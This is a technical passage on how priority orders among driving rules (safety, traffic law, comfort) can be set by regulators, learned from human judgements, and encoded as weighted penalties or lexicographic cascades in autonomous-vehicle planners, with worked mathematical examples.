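When consistent evaluators exist, they all give the same ranking. To compute this ranking, count how many requirements the car meets on each level and compare the counts from the top level down. Phan-Minh and colleagues use an example with safety on the top level, avoiding deadlock on the middle level, and fuel efficiency, comfort and courtesy on the bottom level. An action that meets the requirements for safety, avoiding deadlock and fuel efficiency has the counts (1, 1, 1). One that meets those for safety, comfort and courtesy has (1, 0, 2). The first ranks higher because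 it meets more requirements on the middle level.

Counting removes the developer's freedom by treating unranked requirements on the same level as equally valuable. Treating property and animals as equals is a moral judgement that the regulator may have deliberately avoided. Counting also doesn't measure how badly a car fails a requirement, so unlike a rulebook, it cannot distinguish a light collision from a fatal one.

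### Who sets the priorities

Censi and colleagues propose an "international rulebook" of rules that apply everywhere. Each region would add its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Collin and colleagues likewise describe local laws that refine federal ones, and "house rules" that a developer adds to the legal requirements.

Under the refinement theorem, a regional rule preserves the shared preferences only if it goes below every shared rule, which limits what the shared rules can include. The regional rule about which side of the road to use clearly belongs above passenger comfort, so the international rulebook should leave comfort out, and the manufacturer can add it last.

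Phan-Minh and colleagues propose a short list of priorities that a governing body could impose, with safety first, then avoiding deadlock, then obeying the law. A car could break a traffic law to get out of a deadlock, but only if it could do so safely. Manufacturers would decide where the other rules rank.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister appointed, ranked outcomes in a similar way in its 20 guidelines (2017). Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017) reported that human life should always have priority over property and animal life, and that the ministry said it would implement and enforce the guidelines. In rulebook terms, people outrank both property and animals, and the guideline does not rank those two against each other.

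The guidelines also forbid a car to choose between people by age or physical condition, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans*. The refinement theorem does not rule this out, because a manufacturer could add a rule favouring younger people at the bottom of its rulebook and still preserve every earlier strict preference. The car would then use age to choose between two otherwise identical outcomes. A rulebook can leave two options unranked, but it has no way to specify that they must stay unranked.

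Other official documents recommend a hierarchy or set an overall standard. Collin and colleagues note that Singapore's Technical Reference 68 acknowledges that traffic rules can conflict and advises developers to minimise violations according to a hierarchy. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Their general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

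The British government proposed the same standard that month in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles that ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. It bases its principles partly on five themes: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It does not rank these themes, so developers still need to work out which rule a careful driver would break first, and by how much.

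### Learning priorities from human judgements

Developers could try to answer that question by asking drivers. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and the drivers picked the more reasonable behaviour. The study covered 92 scenarios and 1,682 pairs, and collected 40,560 judgements. The researchers combined these into a score for each trajectory, so that the crowd had one preferred option in every pair.

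The researchers compared these preferences with a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook left 118 pairs incomparable, mostly because one trajectory came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right. On the remaining pairs, its ranking matched the crowd's preference 78.9% of the time. For pairs the rulebook could not rank, the researchers used a small decision tree trained on the judgements.

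*ScenicRules* later tested its own rulebook on the same data. Its default order puts safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, rules that make the car predictable, and precautionary measures.

| Study | Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues | Expert rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% |
| Helou and colleagues | Logistic regression on the 14 scores | 79.1% |
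| Helou and colleagues | Random forest on the 14 scores | 82.3% |
| *ScenicRules* | Default order | 80.9% |
| *ScenicRules* | Default order, tuned thresholds | 81.8% |

The median driver agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, so no method could be expected to score close to 100%. Results also varied by about 2 or 3 percentage points between test splits, and most of the differences in the table are small by comparison. Much of the disagreement came from pairs on which drivers were divided. The expert rulebook with the decision tree matched the crowd on 86.8% of the pairs where drivers were nearly unanimous, but on only 57.4% of those where they were most evenly split.

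A model can have high average agreement and still make serious errors. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 drivers preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that outcome as better, because avoiding pedestrian collisions is its top priority. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, even though the random forest had the highest overall agreement.

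The rulebook failed in a different way on another pair, in which one trajectory went slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 drivers preferred the first. The second ranked higher under the rulebook because driving on the correct side takes priority over clearance, however small the breach. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule when it is below some threshold, which could be learned from data.

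*ScenicRules* uses the crowd's preferences to change the priorities themselves. Its algorithm starts with the default order, tries swapping each pair of rule groups, and keeps the swap that most improves agreement with those preferences. It repeats this until no swap helps. Working with groups keeps the search manageable, since 19 individual rules allow more than 10³⁵ partial orders.

The researchers ran the algorithm separately for each scenario, with the safety-critical group fixed at the top. Agreement rose from about 81% to 85.97%, the same as the best result from trying every order of the other groups. When the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups, agreement reached 85.08%. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to keep clear of them, but most drivers wanted the car to hold its course, so the algorithm ranked predictability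 above clearance.

These gains probably overstate how well the learned orders would work in new situations. Four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so some of the improvement may come from fitting chance disagreements. *ScenicRules* describes no separate test pairs for this step. The pedestrian case may also need a better rule rather than a different order, since the pedestrians closed the gap. The researchers suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause.

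Swapping two groups reverses a priority, so it is not a refinement and can reverse earlier preferences. Fixing the safety-critical group at the top protects the preferences that group determines, but the algorithm can reverse any others. If a regulator has ranked traffic law above comfort, for example, developers would have to stop the algorithm from swapping those groups too. They could restrict learning to pairs of rules that the regulator left incomparable, which would preserve every strict preference in the official rulebook.

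What the algorithm learns also depends on how the rules measure violations. When *ScenicRules* checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell from 80.97% to 78.95%. That change was larger than the improvement from tuning the thresholds.

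## When weighted penalties reproduce a priority order

Most optimisers minimise a single number, so developers usually have to turn their priority order into a single penalty. The obvious approach is to give higher-priority rules much larger weights. Whether any weights are large enough to reproduce the order depends on whether violations change in steps, the form of the penalty, and which trajectories are available.

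### Violations that change in steps

Suppose a planner minimises *W* × *H* + *L*, where *H* is the violation of the higher-priority rule, *L* is the violation of the lower-priority rule, and *W* is a fixed weight. Suppose also that any two different values of *H* are at least *d* apart, and that *L* never varies by more than *M*.

If trajectory *x* does better than *y* on the higher rule, it does better by at least *d*, which lowers its total by at least *W* × *d*. It can lose at most *M* on the lower rule, so *x* has the lower total whenever *W* is greater than *M*/*d*. If the two trajectories tie on the higher rule, the lower rule decides between them. Any weight above *M*/*d* therefore ranks every pair of trajectories the way the priority order does.

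This bound explains why the car in the first section scraped a parked lorry. With one lorry, the car's options differed by at least 2 kilojoules of impact and by at most 5 seconds over the line, so any weight above 2.5 seconds per kilojoule would reproduce the priority order. The car's weight was 5, equivalent to the rate of 0.2 kilojoules per second, so it was high enough. With a row of lorries, the times over the line were ten times as long, which raised the bound to 25, well above the car's unchanged weight.

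With more than two tiers, one step on a tier must add more to the total penalty than the largest possible violations on all lower tiers combined. If every violation is a whole number from 0 to *n*, the weights 1, *n* + 1, (*n* + 1)² and so on, from the lowest tier up, meet this condition. They work like place values. With three tiers and violations from 0 to 9, the weights from the highest tier down are 100, 10 and 1, so violations of 3, 0 and 7 give a total of 307. Some driving planners use rewards based on the same idea, called rank-preserving rewards. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear function to represent a lexicographic rule over discrete attributes.

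The weights soon become too large for ordinary arithmetic. Five tiers with 10,000 steps each need a top weight of 10,001⁴, or about 10¹⁶. Double-precision numbers, the usual format for such calculations, can represent every whole number only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Just above that limit, consecutive values are 2 apart, so a computer stores 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 1 as the same number. If a trajectory breaks the top rule as badly as possible, its total is about 10²⁰, where consecutive values are 16,384 apart. The bottom rule contributes at most 10,000, so rounding can erase it.

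Meunier (2023) describes the same difficulty in airline scheduling, where the airline has to satisfy its most senior pilot first, then the next most senior, and so on. The weights must grow exponentially with the number of pilots, which rules out the method for schedules of realistic size.

Halder and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by storing the total as an integer of any length. They sort each rule's violations into a few levels and give each rule its own block of binary digits. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, collision has two levels (0 and 1), lack of progress has seven and lane departure has four. These need one, three and two binary digits, so the weights are 32, 4 and 1. A trajectory that collides and has a lack-of-progress level of 4 scores 32 + (4 × 4) = 48, while the best trajectory scores 5.

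Sorting violations into levels can change the order, however. If two trajectories fall into the same level on a higher rule, a lower rule decides between them and may favour the one that was slightly worse on the higher rule. In a test with eight requirements and five intervals for each, the discretised problem allowed violations an average of 0.9 larger than necessary, with intervals covering 0 to 10. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average error fell as the number of intervals rose. Ignoring small differences can also be an advantage, because developers may not want a 0.5 km/h difference in speeding to override every lower rule.

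### Continuous violations and exact penalties

If a violation can change by arbitrarily small amounts, *d* is zero and the bound gives no usable weight, but weights can still work. Suppose a car passes a parked van on a road one metre too narrow for the car to keep full clearance and stay in its lane. If the car falls *t* metres short of full clearance, with *t* between 0 and 1, it goes 1 − *t* metres over the line. Clearance has higher priority, so the right answer is *t* = 0.

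With weight *w* on clearance, the total is *wt* + 1 − *t*, which equals 1 + (*w* − 1)*t*. For any *w* above 1, this total rises with *t*, so the planner chooses *t* = 0. The step-size bound allows for the worst case, in which the smallest breach of the higher rule removes the whole violation of the lower one, but here a small breach reduces that violation only slightly.

If the violation of the clearance rule is *t*² instead of *t*, the total becomes *wt*² + 1 − *t*. Its slope, 2*wt* − 1, is zero at *t* = 1/(2*w*). For every weight of at least 0.5, the planner chooses this value of *t*, which is never zero.

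| Weight on clearance | Missing clearance, penalty *t* | Missing clearance, penalty *t*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| 2 | 0 | 25 cm |
| 10 | 0 | 5 cm |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 cm |

The first penalty is a hinge penalty, which is zero while the car stays within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. The second is a squared hinge penalty. They differ in how heavily they penalize the first small excess over the limit.

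Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the rest of the objective would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. In this example the multiplier is 1, because each metre of clearance the car gives up reduces its distance over the line by one metre. A hinge penalty grows by *w* per metre of breach, starting at the limit. If *w* is above the multiplier, no breach lowers the total, so the planner respects the limit exactly. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty. A squared hinge grows at a rate of 2*wt* per metre when the excess is *t*, and this rate is zero at the limit. A small breach therefore adds almost no penalty, and the planner goes past the limit until 2*wt* equals the multiplier.

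If several limits share one weight and the planner sums their hinge penalties, the weight must exceed the largest of their Lagrange multipliers for the penalty to be exact. Kerrigan and Maciejowski discussed exact penalties for soft constraints in model predictive control in 2000.

The multiplier depends on how much breaking the rule improves compliance with other rules and on the weights of those rules, not on how important the rule is. Suppose lane keeping has weight *v*. If each metre of missing clearance saves one metre over the line, the clearance weight must exceed *v*. If it saves three metres, the clearance weight must exceed 3*v*.

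Designers who use squared hinges can compensate by setting the limit slightly inside the real limit, as Gatzke and Doyle did with their soft constraints on particle size. In the van example, adding 1/(2*w*) metres to the required clearance brings the real shortfall to zero. But the correct margin changes with the multiplier, so a margin that is right for one van may be too small or too large for another.

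### The region of weights that works

With several tiers, each weight affects the multipliers of the others, so designers need to know which combinations of weights are exact. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, answer this for convex problems. Their weighted planner minimises

*J*(*z*) + *w*₁*V*₁(*z*) + … + *w*ₗ*V*ₗ(*z*),

where *z* is a trajectory, *V*ᵢ is the total violation of tier *i*, and *J* is a performance cost, such as the deviation from a desired speed. The weight on *J* is always 1. The cascade minimises the tiers one at a time and then *J*.

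A problem is convex if the average of any two available trajectories is also available, and if its violations and cost are no higher than the average of theirs. To see which weights work, plot every trajectory as a point whose coordinates are its violations and its performance cost, and add every point that is worse than one of these. In a convex problem, the result is a convex set. The lexicographic optimum is a point *p*\* on its boundary, with violations *V*₁\*, …, *V*ₗ\* and cost *J*\*. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that the lexicographic optimum minimises the weighted sum exactly when every trajectory satisfies

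*w*₁(*V*₁ − *V*₁\*) + … + *w*ₗ(*V*ₗ − *V*ₗ\*) + (*J* − *J*\*) ≥ 0.

The weights set the tilt of a plane through *p*\*, and they work if the whole set lies on one side of that plane. The normal directions for which this holds form the normal cone at *p*\*, and the weights that work are the part of this cone in which *J* has weight 1. If *p*\* is a sharp corner, the plane can touch it at many angles. If the boundary is smooth at *p*\*, only one angle is possible, and it may correspond to an infinite weight.

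The inequality is close to a restatement of what it means to minimise a sum, but it is useful in a convex problem, where a planner can check it using only the slopes at the optimum. With hinge penalties and linear constraints, the weights that satisfy it form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. This also holds when *J* is a smooth convex function, such as a squared distance.

Their first example has two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each between 0 and 10. The first tier requires *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≤ 8, the second requires *z*₁ ≤ 3, and *J* = −2*z*₁ − *z*₂, so larger numbers give better performance. The cascade can satisfy both tiers, and it chooses (3, 5), where *J* = −11. Two changes could make a breach worthwhile:

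- Raising *z*₂ by one unit improves *J* by 1 and breaks only the first limit, at a cost of *w*₁. So *w*₁ must be at least 1.
- Raising *z*₁ by one unit and lowering *z*₂ by one also improves *J* by 1. The sum stays at 8, so this breaks only the second limit, at a cost of *w*₂. So *w*₂ must be at least 1.

These two conditions are enough, and the region consists of all pairs in which both weights are at least 1. Weights of exactly 1 produce ties, so a designer would choose larger ones. If *w*₁ were 0.5 and *w*₂ were 5, the planner would choose (3, 10), which exceeds the first limit by 5.

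The weights don't have to follow the priority order here because the two limits do not conflict. The pair (2, 100) works, although it gives the lower tier fifty times the weight of the higher one. In the van example the limits do conflict, so the clearance weight must be at least as large as the lane weight.

Engineers often separate the tiers by large fixed factors instead, such as weights of 1,000, 100 and 10. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that in two types of driving scenario they checked, the comfort tier needed a weight of at least about 89 to keep its priority over performance, which had a weight of 1. Comfort's weight of 10 was too small, even though the weights were in the right order.

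In larger problems, comparing slopes gives a system of linear conditions. A limit that the optimal trajectory exceeds contributes its full weight, one that it meets exactly contributes anything from zero to its full weight, and one that it meets with room to spare contributes nothing. Together with the physical limits, these contributions must balance the slope of *J*. A linear program can check whether given weights satisfy the conditions. If the region of weights that do so has an explicit description, a second linear program can find the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it, which leaves the greatest margin for error. For the first example, with both weights restricted to between 1 and 10, the centre is (5.5, 5.5) and the margin is 4.5. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared the predicted regions with direct solutions of 1,000 random problems and found that they agreed at every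 decisive test point.

Calculating the weights starts from the lexicographic optimum, which requires running the cascade first. The weights save time only if they stay valid for later planning steps, which they rarely did in driving simulations.

The second example uses squared hinges. An object starts at position 0 and takes four steps. The performance cost is the squared distance between its final position and 10. The safety tier limits the object's position to 3, the legal tier limits each step to 2, and the comfort tier sets a target of at least 1.5 per step. Under the cascade, the object takes four steps of 0.75 and stops exactly at 3, with a performance cost of 49.

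The weighted planner also takes four equal steps but goes past the limit. If the comfort weight is 1 and the object overshoots by *e*, the total is

(*e* − 7)² + *w*₁*e*² + (3 − *e*)²/4,

which is smallest at *e* = 7.75/(*w*₁ + 1.25). A safety weight of 10 gives an overshoot of 0.69, and a weight of 1,000 still gives 0.008. To keep the overshoot to 0.1, the weight must be at least 76.25. Hajieghrary and colleagues give this threshold as exactly 77.5, but that is the value from their approximation for large weights, in which the overshoot is the multiplier, here 15.5, divided by 2*w*₁. If the penalties were plain hinges, any safety weight of at least 15 would keep the overshoot at zero.

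Hajieghrary and colleagues prove more generally that no finite weight is exact if a squared hinge has a nonzero multiplier at a limit that the lexicographic optimum just meets. For large weights, the excess is roughly inversely proportional to the weight, so halving the excess means doubling the weight. Very large weights can also make a problem harder to solve accurately.

### Linear problems and curved limits

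Operations researchers had already studied which weights reproduce a priority order in linear programs, where all objectives and constraints are linear. According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) showed that suitable weights always exist, described all of them and gave two ways to construct them. They also credit Eisenbrand, Niermann and Skutella (2003) with explicit bounds for combinatorial problems.

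*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a bound for problems with *k* objectives in which all the coefficients are whole numbers. The weights *N*ᵏ⁻¹, …, *N*, 1 reproduce the lexicographic optimum whenever *N* is at least 3 × Δ × *c*. Here Δ is the largest absolute value of any determinant formed from rows and columns of the constraint matrix, and *c* is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective.

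The proof reuses the argument about steps. If a point is not lexicographically optimal, some direction with whole-number entries no larger than Δ improves it. Along that direction, the first objective that changes falls by at least 1, because all the numbers are whole. Each later objective can rise by at most Δ × *c*, which is no more than *N*/3. With weights that are powers of *N*, the fall outweighs all the rises combined. So although the violations are continuous, the planner only has to check a finite set of directions, and along these the changes come in steps.

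The bound is cautious, giving *N* = 3 for the parked van when any weight above 1 is enough. Unlike earlier bounds, it holds for every value of the constraints' right-hand sides, which in driving might include the distance to an obstacle. But the coefficients must stay the same, and they change when a planner makes a new linear approximation of the car's steering at each step.

Weights can fail to reproduce the priority order in a convex problem, even with plain hinges, if the limits are curved. For example, braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. Let *b* be the fraction of full braking force and *s* the fraction of full sideways force, with *b*² + *s*² ≤ 1. The higher-priority rule requires full braking and has violation 1 − *b*, and the lower one requires full sideways force and has violation 1 − *s*. The cascade gives full braking and no steering.

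A weighted planner with weight *w* on braking chooses *b* = *w*/√(*w*² + 1), which is below 1 for every finite weight. At a weight of 10, it uses 99.5% of full braking and about 10% of full sideways force. The boundary is round at full braking, so a tiny loss of braking there allows a much larger gain in sideways force. If the circle is replaced with a polygon that has a corner at full braking, a large enough finite weight again reproduces the priority order exactly. For a regular polygon with eight sides, any weight above 2.42 works, and with 360 sides the weight must be above about 115.

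Sherali and Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) gives counterexamples in which no finite weights reproduce the priority order. Zarepisheh and Khorram's *On the transformation of lexicographic nonlinear multiobjective programs to single objective programs* (2011) covers converting nonlinear problems.

### Why no formula represents the whole order

A weighted penalty can select the best trajectory in one problem without ranking every possible pair of violations correctly. A clearance weight of 2 selects the right trajectory for the parked van. But it also ranks a trajectory that falls 0.1 metres short of full clearance and stays in its lane above one that keeps full clearance and crosses the line by 0.9 metres, because their total penalties are 0.2 and 0.9. The priority order ranks them the other way round. The weight works for the van only because the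 first trajectory isn't available there.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order on the plane. Suppose a function *u* gave every pair of violations a number, with lower numbers for better pairs. For each value *x* of the higher-priority violation, *u*(*x*, 0) would be less than *u*(*x*, 1), so there would be a fraction between them. If *y* is larger than *x*, the pair (*x*, 1) is better than (*y*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is less than *u*(*y*, 0), and the fraction for *x* is smaller than the fraction for *y*. Every real number *x* would therefore have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

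The argument needs a continuous range of values for the higher violation, so it does not apply to the scheme used by Halder and colleagues, which has a finite number of levels. It also does not apply if the weights can be infinitely large or small. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) proves that any lexicographic problem is equivalent to one with a single objective if the number system includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers. The weights are 1, 1/α, 1/α² and so on, where α is infinite. They give a precise meaning to the "preemptive weights" of Charnes and Cooper, but a solver needs special arithmetic to use them.

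### When the trade-off curve is not convex

Many driving problems are not convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the obstacle. Hajieghrary and colleagues note that their vehicle model is not convex either, because the vehicle's motion depends on its heading. They replace the model with a linear approximation at each step, and their guarantee applies to the approximation.

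Without convexity, a weight chosen from the slopes at the optimum can be too small to preserve the priority order. Suppose clearance outranks travel time, and each metre of missing clearance saves one second by shortening the path. If the car gives up half a metre, however, it fits through a gap and saves 10 seconds. Near full clearance the multiplier is 1, so a weight of 2 seconds per metre prevents small reductions in clearance. At that weight, though, going through the gap adds a penalty of only 1 second and saves 10 seconds, so the planner gives up the clearance. Only a weight above 20 prevents this, and finding that threshold requires checking alternatives far from the optimum.

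Weighted sums also cannot select some compromises. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) states that some points on a trade-off curve may not be optimal for any choice of weights. In the earlier example of the car and the van, a weighted sum selected the compromise between passing 60 cm too close and spending 4 seconds over the line. Suppose this compromise had been worse, at 40 cm too close and 2 seconds over the line. No other option would dominate it, since each would be worse on one of the two rules.

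If one second over the line counts as much as *q* centimetres of missing clearance, the three options have total penalties of 60, 4*q* and 40 + 2*q*. The compromise beats the first option only if *q* is below 10, and it beats the second only if *q* is above 20. No value of *q* meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise.

Other ways of combining the violations can select the compromise. Dividing each violation by its largest value gives scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first two options and (0.67, 0.5) for the compromise. The weighted Chebyshev method, which minimises the largest scaled violation instead of the sum, selects the compromise because 0.67 is less than 1. Squaring the scaled violations before adding them also selects it, with a total of 0.69 against 1 for each of the others. Squaring favours compromises because it gives small violations disproportionately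 small penalties, which is also why a squared hinge lets a planner exceed a limit.

### Why a single sum cannot leave rules unranked

A weighted sum gives every trajectory a number, so it ranks every pair of trajectories, including pairs that a partial order is meant to leave unranked.

Giving such pairs equal totals does not solve the problem. In the obstacle example from Censi and colleagues, squeezing past in the lane (*b*) would have to tie with both the short path over the boundary (*c*) and the long one (*d*), although *c* is strictly better than *d*. No scoring function can meet all three conditions, whatever its weights.

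Several weighted sums together can represent the partial order. Suppose the paths are 50, 52, 55 and 60 metres long, path length has a weight of 1, and blockage has a weight of 44. In the first column of totals, the remaining two rules, lane keeping and clearance, have weights of 22 and 11 respectively. In the second column, these two weights are swapped.

| Trajectory | Total, lane keeping higher | Total, clearance higher |
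|---|---|---|
| *a*: gets stuck | 105 | 116 |
| *b*: squeezes past in lane | 63 | 74 |
| *c*: short path over the boundary | 77 | 66 |
| *d*: long path over the boundary | 82 | 71 |

Both sums, like the rulebook, put *a* last and rank *c* above *d*. The sums differ in how they rank *b* against *c* and *b* against *d*, the two pairs that the rulebook leaves incomparable.

In any finite rulebook where no two rules have equal rank, one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good under every completion of the order. If *x* is not at least as good as *y*, then *x* does worse than *y* on some rule *r* and no better on any rule that outranks *r*. A completion can put those higher rules first and *r* next, and *y* is strictly better under that completion.

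If violations change in steps, a developer could represent a rulebook as a list of weight vectors, one for each completion. The list grows quickly, since ten unranked rules have more than 3.6 million completions.

### What weights do well

With three tiers and a performance cost, a cascade requires solving four optimisation problems at every planning step, while a weighted sum requires solving one. The difference matters for a controller that plans ten or more times a second.

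A weighted sum can also be smooth. Squared hinges have no kinks, so a solver can follow the slope of the total towards a better trajectory. Plain hinges have a kink at the limit, but a planner can remove it by adding a variable for the size of each breach. The integer score used by Halder and colleagues reproduces the priority order over its levels, but it stays flat and then jumps as the trajectory changes, so a solver can't use its slope for guidance. They use a solver that samples many trajectories and compares their scores.

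The third advantage of weights is that they allow graded trade-offs, which a strict order rules out. Many drivers would give up 0.5% of their braking force to get 10% of their steering force. The drivers whom Helou and colleagues consulted likewise preferred going slightly onto the wrong side of the road to passing far too close to a vehicle. A squared hinge penalizes small breaches lightly and large ones heavily.

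Developers can use the multiplier to choose how much violation to allow. In the van example, a squared penalty with a weight of 10 allows 5 cm of missing clearance. But if each metre of missing clearance saved four metres over the line, the same weight would allow 20 cm. To keep a fixed tolerance, the planner would have to adjust the weight for each situation or set the tolerance as a separate constraint.

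## What happens to higher-priority rules when lower ones are relaxed

Censi and colleagues expect regulators to set the most important rules and leave the rest to manufacturers, so the lower rules will differ between vehicles and change over time. A regulator needs to know whether changing a comfort or efficiency rule can make a car less safe. Within a single planning step, a total order prevents this. A partial order prevents it only for some rules, and a weighted sum at best limits the loss of safety.

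### Four meanings of "relax"

A developer can relax a rule in four ways:

- delete it, so that the planner ignores its violations
- loosen its threshold, for example by raising a speed limit
- lower its weight, if the planner uses a weighted sum
- accept a near-optimal value, so that the planner may exceed the lowest violation it could achieve by a set amount, called slack

A threshold sets a fixed limit on violations, while slack sets a limit relative to the best the vehicle can achieve at the time. Suppose a car must keep one metre from parked vehicles. A threshold of 10 cm allows up to 10 cm of missing clearance on every road. If the car can't avoid missing the required clearance by at least 30 cm, a slack of 10 cm allows it to miss by up to 40 cm. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines a relative slack, which accepts any action whose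 value is within a given percentage of the best. When the lowest achievable violation is zero, relative slack allows no violation at all.

Designers often allow slack on a higher-priority goal so that lower ones can improve. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein give the example of a semi-autonomous car whose first goal is to minimise its time on the road and whose second is to maximise the time it drives itself. A small slack on the first goal would let the car take a slightly slower route on which it can drive itself for longer. This deliberately sacrifices some performance on the higher goal, whereas slack on a lower rule is meant to leave the higher ones unaffected.

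### Why a total order protects higher tiers

After minimising each tier, a cascade keeps only the trajectories that achieve the minimum. Halder and colleagues write this as a series of optimisation problems, each fixing the violations of all higher tiers at the values already found.

The best value at each tier therefore depends only on that tier and the ones above it:

1. The set that remains after tier 1 depends only on the available trajectories and the rules in tier 1.
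2. Suppose the set that remains after tier *k* − 1 depends only on the available trajectories and tiers 1 to *k* − 1. The planner finds the lowest violation of tier *k* within that set, so this value and the new remaining set depend only on the available trajectories and tiers 1 to *k*.
3. By induction, the same is true of every tier.

The final trajectory belongs to all of these sets, so it achieves the best value at each tier. A developer can add, delete or rewrite rules below tier *k* without changing the final violations of tiers 1 to *k*. This holds if each minimum exists and the change doesn't affect which trajectories are available.

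Relaxing a lower rule can still change the trajectory. Suppose the top rule requires one metre of clearance from cyclists and a lower rule requires 1.5 metres. If a developer deletes the lower rule, the car may pass at one metre instead of 1.5, although it satisfies the top rule in both cases.

Solvers have limited precision, so they can't hold a higher tier at exactly its best value. *Distributed Multi-Step Model Predictive Control for Consensus* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to allow a very small slack. If tier *k* has slack δ, changes to lower tiers can move its violation by at most δ, because the range of accepted values depends only on tier *k* and the tiers above it.

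### What a partial order protects

A partial order gives a weaker guarantee. Call a group of rules a top set if every rule in it outranks every rule outside it. A trajectory that is undominated under the whole rulebook is also undominated under the top set alone.

To see why, suppose *x* is undominated under the whole rulebook, but *y* is strictly better than *x* on the top set alone. Then *y* does better than *x* on at least one rule in the top set. That rule outranks every rule outside the set, so its gain makes up for any losses there. Gains within the top set make up for *y*'s losses within it, so *y* is at least as good as *x* under the whole rulebook. But *x* is not at least as good as *y*, because *x* has a loss in the top set that no gain there makes up for, and no rule outside the set outranks the ones inside. So *y* is strictly better than *x* under the whole rulebook, which contradicts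 the assumption. The result also follows from the theorem of Censi and colleagues that adding rules below all the others preserves every strict preference.

The guarantee does not fix the scores on the top set. In the car-and-obstacle example, blockage, lane keeping and clearance form a top set above path length. The car may squeeze past in its lane or take the short path over the boundary. If the manufacturer breaks the tie by path length, the car stays in its lane, which is the shorter of the two options. If the manufacturer deletes the path-length rule and chooses the smoothest path instead, the car might cross the boundary, which would change its lane-keeping score even though no available trajectory is strictly better on the top set. The scores are fixed only if the top set is itself a total order, for instance when it contains a single rule about human safety.

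The group must also outrank every rule outside it; it is not enough that no outside rule outranks the group. Suppose protecting people outranks protecting property and animals, and a rule against shifting cargo ranks below people and property but is unranked against animals. Two trajectories tie on people and property, but one injures two animals and shifts no cargo, while the other injures one animal and shifts some cargo. The second trajectory is strictly better until the cargo rule is added, which makes the two incomparable, so the car may injure the extra animal to keep its cargo still.

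Relaxing one rule can change how much the car violates another rule that is incomparable to it. Suppose rules *a* and *b* are incomparable, and the car has two plans. The first scores 0 on *a* and 5 on *b*, and the second scores 3 on *a* and 0 on *b*. A manufacturer that ranks *b* first gets the second plan, which violates *a* by 3. If the manufacturer then forgives violations of *b* up to 5, both plans score 0 on *b*, so rule *a* decides between them and the violation of *a* falls to 0. The relaxation also changes what the original rulebook permits, because neither plan dominated the other before, but the first is now strictly better.

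Here relaxing *b* helped *a*, but it can also do harm when there is a third rule. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are all incomparable, and a manufacturer ranks them in the order *b*, *c*, *a*. The car can choose between these plans:

| Plan | Rule *b* | Rule *c* | Rule *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The car starts with the first plan because that plan does better on *b*. Once the manufacturer forgives violations of *b* up to 5, the car chooses by rule *c* and switches to the second plan. The violation of *a* rises from 0 to 3, although nobody changed rule *a* or its place in the order. A regulator who wants to protect *a* from changes to *b* has to rank *a* above *b*.

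### How deleting a rule can break a weighted scheme

In a weighted sum, a lower rule can help to enforce a higher one, and the higher rule may fail without it. Suppose a delivery robot can pass pedestrians at any speed *s* from 0 to 10 metres per second. The higher-priority rule limits its speed to 4 to protect the pedestrians, and the lower one limits it to 3 to protect fragile cargo. Each rule has a weight of 3, and each metre per second earns a reward of 5. The robot minimises

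3 max(0, *s* − 4) + 3 max(0, *s* − 3) − 5*s*.

Up to 3 m/s, each extra metre per second lowers the total by 5. Between 3 and 4 m/s, the cargo penalty cuts this reduction to 2. Above 4 m/s, both penalties apply and each extra metre per second raises the total by 1. The robot therefore drives at 4 m/s, which breaks the cargo rule by 1 m/s and satisfies the pedestrian rule.

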